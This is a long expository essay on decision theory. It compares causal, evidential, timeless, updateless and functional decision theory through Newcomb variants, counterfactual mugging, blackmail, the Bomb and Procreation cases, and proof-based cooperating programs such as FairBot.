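Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against her twin. The payoffs are 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. She first looks for a proof that either act gets her 3, and finds none because the twin always does what she does. She then looks for a proof that either act gets her 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

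To use a graph, someone has to find the agent's algorithm in the world, give it a node, and work out which other algorithms change with it. A proof covers all this implicitly, wherever the agent's code is and whatever language a copy is written in, so the procedure is very short to state. But the agent can do nothing useful when the proofs don't exist, which can happen when the world involves chance or when other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

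The procedure also gives bad advice about anyone other than the agent who runs it. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to find the best act for a program that always chooses "low". The acts "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never chooses "medium", there is a proof that if it chooses "medium", it gets 3. If the procedure considers "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". This can't happen when the agent asks about herself, because a proof that she will not take an act would lead her to act in a way that contradicts it. The procedure therefore relies on a peculiarity of self-reference, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to interpret impossible suppositions in general.

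A causal theorist's more basic complaint is that the agent acts on the wrong kind of "if". He can accept every theorem she proves in Newcomb's problem, including that if she takes both boxes, she gets $1,000, just as he agrees that two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Her proofs give her a principled way to find out which facts go together with her choice, but implication alone doesn't separate what depends on her choice from what merely follows from it. In Drescher's example with the digit of π, for instance, an agent who adds "I can see the million" to her axioms can prove that if she takes both boxes, the digit is zero.

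### An agent who can out-compute her predictor

In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's code to the end. A predictor with too little computing power to do this could instead search for a proof of at most a million steps that the agent will take one box, and fill the opaque box only if he finds one. The agent can search for much longer, so she can repeat his whole search and learn whether he filled the box.

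If the agent learns that the box is empty, she can prove that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If she learns that it is full, she can prove that the payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. She takes both boxes in either case. If the predictor's axioms are sound, he can't have found a proof that she takes only one, so the box is empty and she gets $1,000. He may even have found a short proof that she will work out his prediction and take both. A simpler program that just returns "one box" would get the million, because the predictor can easily tell what it does.

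So the agent does worse because she can calculate more. The prediction still depends on how she decides, but once she has proved what it is, she treats it as fixed whichever action she considers. She ends up reasoning like a causal decision theorist, although she was not designed to. In the discussion of his 2011 post, Slepnev said he and Nesov had no good account of this case.

Dai had encountered the underlying difficulty in 2009, in the discussion under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He suggested that decisions have a *logical* order that can differ from their order in time. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B moves first logically. B can treat A's decision as a response to its own, while A has to take B's decision as given. In Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, the agent moves second in this logical order.

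Dai thought that moving second is a disadvantage, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out the window forces the other to swerve. Other participants found games in which moving second helps, such as rock-paper-scissors, and Dai accepted these examples. He still thought that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less.

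But he then noticed that calculating less may not help her, because her opponents may decide to do the same or may not believe that she has done so. A player who really is less capable doesn't have this problem, and Dai asked why TDT should produce "stupid winners". Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that it does. He saw his theory as built partly on the central intuition that more computing power, knowledge or self-control should not harm a rational agent. He also argued that, since both players want to move logically first, probably neither will. That leaves open what the agent should do when she faces a weak predictor. The simplest remedy would be for her to ignore what she has proved about the prediction, but TDT has no rule for deciding which proofs to ignore.

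### Submitting a program to play the prisoner's dilemma

Dai also devised the game in which a submitted CDT program exploits programs that run TDT, and its outcome also depends on who moves first. In his full version, Omega, a powerful being who often runs such games in thought experiments, has built two AIs that follow TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples, so neither cares what the other gets. You design a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the first two. He then picks two of the three at random to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without telling them who their opponent is.

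Two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. Because each of Omega's AIs may be facing the other, both cooperate even if you submit a CDT program. That program then gets 6, whereas a TDT program would have gotten 5. Omega's AIs would cooperate as long as the chance of facing a defector was below 80%.

Yudkowsky replied that the game is outside the class of problems TDT covers because of how Omega's AIs respond to your program. If your program defects whatever they do, they have no reason to defect, whereas a TDT program would defect if they defected.

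He also suggested that the CDT program is a distraction, because you made the decision to defect when you submitted it, and Omega's AIs could realise this. Dai then removed the designer from the game. You now play for yourself, and Omega's AIs get a copy of your source code and move before you. If you are a causal agent, they know that you will defect whatever they do, and they cooperate. A TDT agent would therefore want to rewrite herself as a causal agent before they read her code. Yudkowsky answered that if she has good reason to do that, she should defect without rewriting herself. But Dai's point was that rewriting herself makes her indistinguishable from players who were already causal agents.

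In the end, Yudkowsky compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. If TDT agents meet such a card only rarely, they may be right to keep cooperating. The card then collects 6, but this doesn't make it more rational than they are. He admitted that this argument needed care, because a card that reads "take only one box" does better in Newcomb's problem than a causal agent does. He thought the real gap in his theory was that it had no account of logical order.

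The cardboard reply is uncomfortable for him because, in the same post, he had criticised philosophers for holding that rational agents systematically lose, and had told them to look at who ends up with the money. Yet when the CDT program ends up with more, he denies that this shows it to be more rational, which is close to what two-boxers say about rich one-boxers. Dai noticed the resemblance himself. The cases differ in that the causal agent profits only while there are enough TDT agents to cooperate. But the best program for one player to submit can differ from the program that would be best if everyone submitted it, and TDT agents win only by the second standard.

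### Programs that cooperate by proof

In Dai's game, only Omega's AIs could read the other player's code. If both players can read each other's code, they can cooperate without being copies. The crudest way to use the other player's code is to cooperate only if its text is identical to one's own, but then an extra space in the other program prevents cooperation.

A more flexible program, called FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When two FairBots play each other, the reasoning seems circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate.

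1. Suppose there is a proof of C.
2. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and C is true.
3. We have now proved "if there is a proof of C, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C.
4. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which led the agent to choose $5 over $10, here leads both players to the better outcome. FairBot is safe against a program that always defects, since a sound proof system can't prove that such a program cooperates. The argument also works without an oracle, because a version of Löb's theorem applies to proof searches of limited length if the limit is high enough.

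The two programs don't even have to compute the same function. Suppose the second one follows FairBot's rule but always defects against programs of more than 10,000 lines. It treats some opponents differently from FairBot, but the same proof still works if FairBot has at most 10,000 lines.

Other programs replace the proof with a simulation. Caspar Oesterheld designed one in 2019 that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever, because eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates and each program up the chain copies it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a paper from 2025, extends this design to many more games. It also shows that unless simulation-based programs share a source of random numbers, they can't sustain every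 outcome that programs able to read each other's code can sustain in principle.

People who write such programs under time pressure often use simpler methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many entries just checked whether the opponent's code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program can't do much computation on its opponent.

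Whether cooperation by proof involves subjunctive dependence depends on the definition. FairBot and its variant don't qualify under the definition that requires two systems to compute the same function, but they seem to qualify under the looser one. If the variant's function had returned "defect", there would have been no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot would have defected. The same is true with the two programs swapped. A graph of this mutual dependence would need arrows in both directions, but Yudkowsky's formula requires a graph without loops.

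There are also cases where FairBot's choice doesn't depend on what its opponent does. Suppose FairBot relies on the axioms of Peano arithmetic and meets a program that consults an oracle and cooperates if Peano arithmetic is consistent. The program cooperates, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does, so FairBot defects, just as it would have if the program had defected. FairBot's choice depends on what it can prove about its opponent, which often but not always matches what the opponent does. The same is true of a predictor who reasons about an agent without running her code.

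A player doesn't need FDT to see the value of FairBot. If she submits her program before the opponent reads it, her choice of program causes the opponent's response, so a causal decision theorist can recommend FairBot too. FairBot never compares payoffs or evaluates what would happen if its own output were different. It avoids impossible suppositions because its designer has already decided how it should respond to each opponent.

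## When the agent already knows what was predicted

If an agent can calculate more than her predictor, she can work out what he predicted, and she then has trouble justifying taking only one box. Gary Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so she can tell what he predicted just by looking. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he expected the agent to leave behind the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. He is right 99% of the time, and she sees that both boxes are full.

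CDT still recommends taking both boxes. EDT now does too, because once the agent has seen the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing. She would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the million. FDT nevertheless recommends leaving the $1,000.

### Imagining an empty box while looking at a full one

The agent's observation is an input to her decision function. Fiona's graph therefore has one variable for what her function returns when she sees a full box and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. The predictor forecasts the first output and fills the box or leaves it empty based on this forecast, which determines which output she acts on.

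Fiona has seen a full box, so she intervenes on the first variable. Let *q* be the chance that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second one was empty.

1. She sets the variable to "one box". With a probability of 99%, the predictor has foreseen this and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise he has left the box empty, the other output controls her act, and she gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The expected payoff is $990,000 + $10*q*.
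2. She sets the variable to "both boxes". With a probability of 1%, the predictor has wrongly filled the box and she gets $1,001,000. Otherwise the box is empty, and she again gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The expected payoff is $10,010 + $990*q*.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the first term of the second sum as "$110,00", which is a misprint.)

One-boxing is better whatever *q* is. *q* should be 1, since the predictor considers only what she would do on seeing a full box, and she gains nothing by leaving $1,000 next to an empty one. The expected payoffs are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Schwarz describes a looser version, in which a demon forecasts whether she will take one box, and he takes FDT to recommend leaving the $1,000 even when she can see that the other box is empty. FDT doesn't recommend this in Yudkowsky and Soares's version.

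Fiona includes a 99% chance of an empty box in the second sum, although she knows the box in front of her is full. She is asking what would follow if her current reasoning ended in "both boxes". The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. In that case, she would have seen an empty box and never gone through this reasoning.

If she kept the full box fixed instead, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares do begin their calculation with an expression that conditions on her seeing a full box, but this looks like another slip, because neither their general equation nor the sums that follow include that condition.

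### Three ways of treating an observation

The agent in Yudkowsky's 2009 and 2010 accounts of timeless decision theory takes her starting state as given. This works well when that state includes a craving for gum, because the craving doesn't depend on her decision. With transparent boxes, her starting state includes the sight of the million, which does depend on what she would decide. She takes both boxes if she keeps the million fixed when she imagines a different output, but only one if she lets the money change with the output.

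The 2009 formula doesn't determine which of these she should do. In the abstract of *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims results for the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the gum problem and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The agent doesn't see the prediction before choosing in any of these problems, so the results are no reason to think that TDT gives the same answer as FDT here.

The theories differ more clearly in counterfactual mugging, a problem Dai works through in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

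Dai's agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts reliably and she is disposed to pay, she ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If she is disposed to refuse, she has $100 either way. She pays because paying has the higher average. A timeless agent who conditions on heads keeps her $100, because on either reading of the rule the coin's result doesn't depend on her decision. The entry *Timeless Decision Theory* on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky and Dai developed these ideas, calls Dai's theory clearly superior to TDT in some cases.

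Dai's agent is "updateless" because she never explicitly revises her probabilities. When she receives an input, she chooses the output that is best on average across all possible worlds, weighted by her original probabilities. She can ignore any world where she never receives that input and where nothing depends on how she would respond to it. After heads, she still has to consider tails, because Omega's payment after tails depends on what she would do after heads.

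She still learns from evidence in ordinary cases. Dai has her predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, her best estimate of the probability that the next is red is 4/9, just as if she had updated. This is because her answer after a red first ball affects her score only when the first ball is red, and in 4/9 of those cases the second is red too. Updating gives a different result only when her response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she observes something else.

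FDT also recommends paying Omega if the agent's probability distribution still gives tails a 50% chance, because FDT's equation uses the observation to select a variable. But Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent's model of the world to include what she has observed, and Fiona presumably learned from experience that her predictor is usually right. They give no rule for deciding which observations belong in the model and which only select the variable. If Fiona's model included the result of the toss, she would refuse to pay.

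Yudkowsky and Soares say in two footnotes that they would prefer the agent to choose a *policy*, meaning an act for every observation she might make. Soares and Fallenstein had earlier described policy selection as a recent insight. With transparent boxes, there are four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
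| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy consists of the acts Fiona would choose one at a time. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, choosing policies rather than individual acts matters only in some multi-agent problems.

### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes to a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and she counts death as a loss of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy.

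Once she is in the city, an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps her money. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. An FDT agent pays. If her function returns "pay", she has a 1% chance of dying and a 99% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10,990. If it returns "refuse", she has a 99% chance of dying, an expected loss of $990,000.

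The rescue corresponds to the million in the box, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people are influenced by how vividly each story presents the money or the danger, or by the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But the moral difference may be real. The hitchhiker made a promise to someone who saved her life, and if keeping it is worth more than $1,000 to her, CDT recommends paying too. People may therefore think she should pay without accepting FDT.

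Mechanical blackmail, a problem Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, involves no promise. A blackmailer has information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that sends the agent a letter and then publishes the information unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He can't stop the program once it is running. Since he doesn't want to incriminate himself, he runs it only if he predicts that she will pay.

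Once the blackmail letter arrives, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can therefore safely target agents who follow either theory. An FDT agent refuses, because she reasons that if her decision function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would have foreseen this and left her alone.

We can also work out what she should do if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that he always recognises someone who would pay, but mistakes someone who would refuse for a payer with probability *e*. An agent who would pay always loses $1,000. An agent who would refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability *e*. Refusing is better when

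*e* × $1,000,000 < $1,000

so FDT recommends refusing if *e* is below 0.1% and paying if it is above. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side. At 0.09%, refusing costs an average of $900, so the agent refuses. They say that she would pay at "0.011%", but refusing would then cost an average of only $110. They presumably mean 0.11%, at which it costs $1,100.

If the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09%, an FDT agent who receives the letter knows that the blackmailer mispredicted her. She still refuses to pay the $1,000 and loses $1,000,000. Schwarz lowers the demand to $1 and stipulates that no future blackmailer will learn whether she paid. He calls refusing insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

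A reader correctly replied that FDT recommends paying a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. For a demand of $1 and a loss of $1,000,000, FDT recommends paying if the error rate is above one in a million. But Schwarz answered that his objection requires only a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing.

Schwarz also points out that FDT doesn't evaluate refusing by imagining that the agent refuses. If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, FDT considers only a scenario in which no letter comes and there is nothing to refuse. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop writing about what would happen if the agent *performed* an act and to write only about what would happen if FDT *returned* it. This wording describes their calculation better, but it makes it harder to see why the result should guide someone who is holding the letter.

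### A bomb in the box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a more extreme example. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty and costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never be predicted again.

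MacAskill says that FDT recommends taking Left. If your function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. If you value your life at *D* dollars, the expected cost of returning "Left" is *D* divided by 10²⁴, which is less than $100 unless *D* is at least 10²⁶.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle. One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, but MacAskill says that a similar principle could cover agents who are nearly certain.

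His argument depends on what the simulated agent saw, which he leaves open. If the simulation included the bomb and the note, its output depends on what your function returns for the inputs you now have, and FDT recommends Left. If the simulated agent saw something else, the predictor learned nothing about how you would respond to the bomb, and FDT can recommend Right for the same reason that Fiona takes the $1,000 next to an empty box.

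Suppose the simulated agent saw the bomb. Then a defence that one of Schwarz's readers offered in the blackmail case also applies here. If you decide to take Left, you are almost certainly not the real person, because the real person would almost never see a bomb. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defence is stronger for Bomb, because here the predictor did run a simulation. If the simulated agent was conscious, you may be unable to tell that you are not that agent, as Neal argued about Newcomb's problem. But then you aren't certain what taking Left would do, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. If you know that you are real, the defence gives you no reason to take Left.

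A defender of FDT can also point out that the hitchhiker violates Guaranteed Payoffs when she pays the driver. She is safely in the city, she knows the outcome of each act, and paying leaves her $1,000 poorer. Anyone who accepts the principle must say that a purely selfish hitchhiker should not pay. Causal theorists already say this, so Bomb may not persuade anyone who has firmly taken a side. But it shows how much an FDT agent may have to give up for the sake of an outcome she knows didn't happen.

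### The father who chose to have a child

In Bomb, FDT at least follows a policy that would nearly always have served the agent well. Schwarz's example Procreation is meant to show that FDT can leave its followers worse off even on average. A man is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that having one would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having a child, he might never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have the child.

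Let *s* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same computation as his own, and suppose that his father would have had him if it didn't. Let *E* be the value to him of a happy life and *M* the amount by which the misery reduces that value. Having the child is worth *E* − *M*. Not having one is worth (1 − *s*) × *E*, because he then exists only if his father's choice came from a different computation. Under FDT, he should have the child when *M* is less than *s* × *E*. At *s* = 10%, this means he should have the child if the misery removes less than a tenth of the value of a happy life.

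CDT recommends that the agent not have the child, because the agent himself already exists. Of two men with the same kind of father, the one who follows CDT has the better life.

Several readers objected that the story is incoherent because the father's existence would also have to depend on his own father's choice, and so on back. The first man in the line owed his existence to something else, so he had no reason to make himself miserable, and the line would have ended with him. If the father's existence didn't depend on such a choice, he faced a different problem from his son's, and FDT could have given him a different answer.

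Schwarz replied that he had said only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, a belief that could be mistaken. It is hard to see how the man could think it very likely that his father did, once he considers his earlier ancestors. But if he values existence enough, even a small *s* will do. Schwarz said he would accept correction from anyone who properly applied FDT to the case, but doing so requires knowing when two people's choices come from the same computation.

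### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full. The first is that a CDT or EDT agent who knew about the transparent boxes in advance would commit to taking only one. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. Making commitments takes foresight and can cost money, whereas an FDT agent gets the benefit without preparing.

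A causal theorist can answer, as he did for the opaque box, that the commitment is rational because it helps cause the prediction, while the act is not rational because it comes too late to do so. An agent who bound herself no longer has a choice, and one who didn't can't change the prediction by acting as if she had.

MacAskill relates this to a distinction in moral philosophy. A theory can evaluate acts, characters, rules or ways of deciding, and the best of one kind may not fit with the best of another. Some rule-consequentialists, for example, judge rules by their consequences but judge acts by whether they follow the best rules, so a right act may have worse consequences than a wrong one. MacAskill couldn't tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper which of these FDT is supposed to evaluate. If it evaluates ways of deciding, a causal theorist can agree that FDT is often a good one to have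 and still recommend taking both boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if the best theory of rational choice endorses it. They expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, and as far as they know, FDT recommends itself in every fair problem. Even after receiving the blackmail letter, Fiona wouldn't want to switch to CDT, because she imagines that someone who would switch would receive more letters. This makes FDT more consistent over time than CDT. But the causal theorist rejects her method of imagining alternatives, so a conclusion she reaches with it can't show him that the method is right.

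The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that we see leaving the $1,000 as cooperation with one's past self and stop treating this as a dispute within decision theory. The recommendations stay the same in practice, but the advice in Bomb becomes less bizarre, since people do sometimes keep promises even when doing so harms them terribly. However, someone who first heard of the predictor when she saw the bomb would have made no promise to keep.

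### Paying for a blindfold

The second argument is that information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. With transparent boxes, an EDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000. If she were blindfolded and the predictor had accounted for this, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and expect $990,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Fiona would gain nothing from a blindfold, because she takes one box either way.

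A CDT agent gains nothing from a blindfold either, because she takes both boxes with or without it. In this problem, the argument therefore counts only against EDT. It also counts against CDT in the blackmail case, because a CDT agent would pay up to $1,000 for a mailbox that the blackmailer knew was sealed.

One objection is that the agent does worse in these cases because somebody else has predicted how she will respond to the information, not because the information does harm. The rule that information can't hurt holds for a person deciding alone, but economists know many games in which a player does worse because others know that she is informed. FDT avoids the harm by having the agent act as if she didn't have the information. In Bomb, an FDT agent whose simulation saw the same things would take Left whether or not she looked into the box, although looking could have saved her life.

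### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares think the first two arguments get their force from the third, that FDT agents end up with more. They say everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her for fear that she would learn the correct theory and do worse.

Schwarz answers that whether FDT agents do better depends on how we measure success. With transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the average winnings are:

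| | Takes one box on seeing the million | Takes both boxes on seeing the million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who meets the predictor | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| Those who see the million | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those who see an empty box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers do better overall because 99% of them see the million, compared with 1% of two-boxers. Among people who see the same thing, two-boxers do at least as well. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the overall comparison. Schwarz prefers to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, which favours the comparison among people who see the same thing. He admits that he can't prove his test is better.

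One reader thought the second row should not count, because a perfect predictor would never show a two-boxer the million. Schwarz replied that he had meant all his predictors to be fallible, so a few two-boxers do see it.

The first row shows which kind of agent the daughter's parents should raise, and causal theorists can agree that it favours FDT here. Schwarz adds that there are other ways to make an agent who does well. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission won't pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin will cooperate with her. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

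Another reader objected that this confuses what an agent wants with how she pursues it. If we can adjust her goals whenever her theory leads to a bad result, we can no longer use results to compare theories. The objection is a good reason not to count pride as a success for CDT, but it doesn't show that an agent without pride should refuse to pay.

### Rewarding irrationality

Causal theorists have long said that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky reports that they compare it to a superintelligence that pays people for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky and Soares give their own example, in which a predictor rewards only people who follow the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would conclude that this rule is rational just because the people who follow it get rich.

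Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor fills the box whenever he expects the agent to take only that box, however she reasons. They say he therefore punishes agents for two-boxing rather than for being rational. They also argue that dismissing a new theory's success in this way begs the question. We have independent reasons to reject the alphabetical rule, because it gives terrible advice almost everywhere else, but whether one-boxing is rational is the point in dispute.

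This does distinguish the predictor from someone who pays people for their beliefs. But if taking both boxes is rational, a predictor who punishes everyone who does it also punishes rational agents, even if he isn't trying to. The causal theorist begs the question if he uses this punishment to prove that two-boxing is rational. If he has another argument for two-boxing, he can still use the punishment to explain why rational people would end up poorer.

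### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, since someone could always pay people for following EDT. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems, which they define informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in that problem. They have not found an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but they admit they can't yet define fairness formally.

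Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because what the agent gets also depends on what is in the box, which she can't influence. FDT does best only if "depends" means roughly what FDT takes it to mean, so its success in fair problems isn't independent evidence for the theory.

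A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describes a different difficulty. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses, whereas a CDT agent may win. The punishment depends only on what the player does, so the problem seems to satisfy the informal definition of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares still consider it intuitively unfair to Fiona, and say we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself.

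An example that a reader suggested to Schwarz, and that Schwarz tidied up, shows how much this matters. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend when she asked. She found that it would recommend returning the $9, which amused her so much that she gave him $20. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only $10.

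If Fred follows FDT, he compares $11 with $10 and returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. The reader thought that the problem was fair by any normal definition, because Alice would have given Fred the same amount whichever theory he followed. If we add a version in which Alice works out what CDT would recommend instead, Fred ends up with:

| | Fred follows FDT | Fred follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
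| Alice works out what FDT recommends | $11 | $20 |
| Alice works out what CDT recommends | $10 | $10 |

CDT does better than FDT in the first row, and they tie in the second. If we instead compare FDT in the first row with CDT in the second, as suggested in the footnote, FDT does better, with $11 to CDT's $10.

The same choice arises in Procreation. In Schwarz's comparison, the follower of FDT and the follower of CDT each have a father who followed FDT, and the follower of CDT does better. One reader objected that the two men face different payoffs. That reader was in effect assuming that each man's father followed the same theory as his son, in which case the follower of CDT might never have been born.

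A defender of FDT could call both examples unfair because the outcome depends partly on the result of someone else's reasoning. But the same is true of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce their theory. They say it is still unclear whether a problem that is unfair to one theory always has a matching problem for another, or how to construct the matching problem in a principled way.
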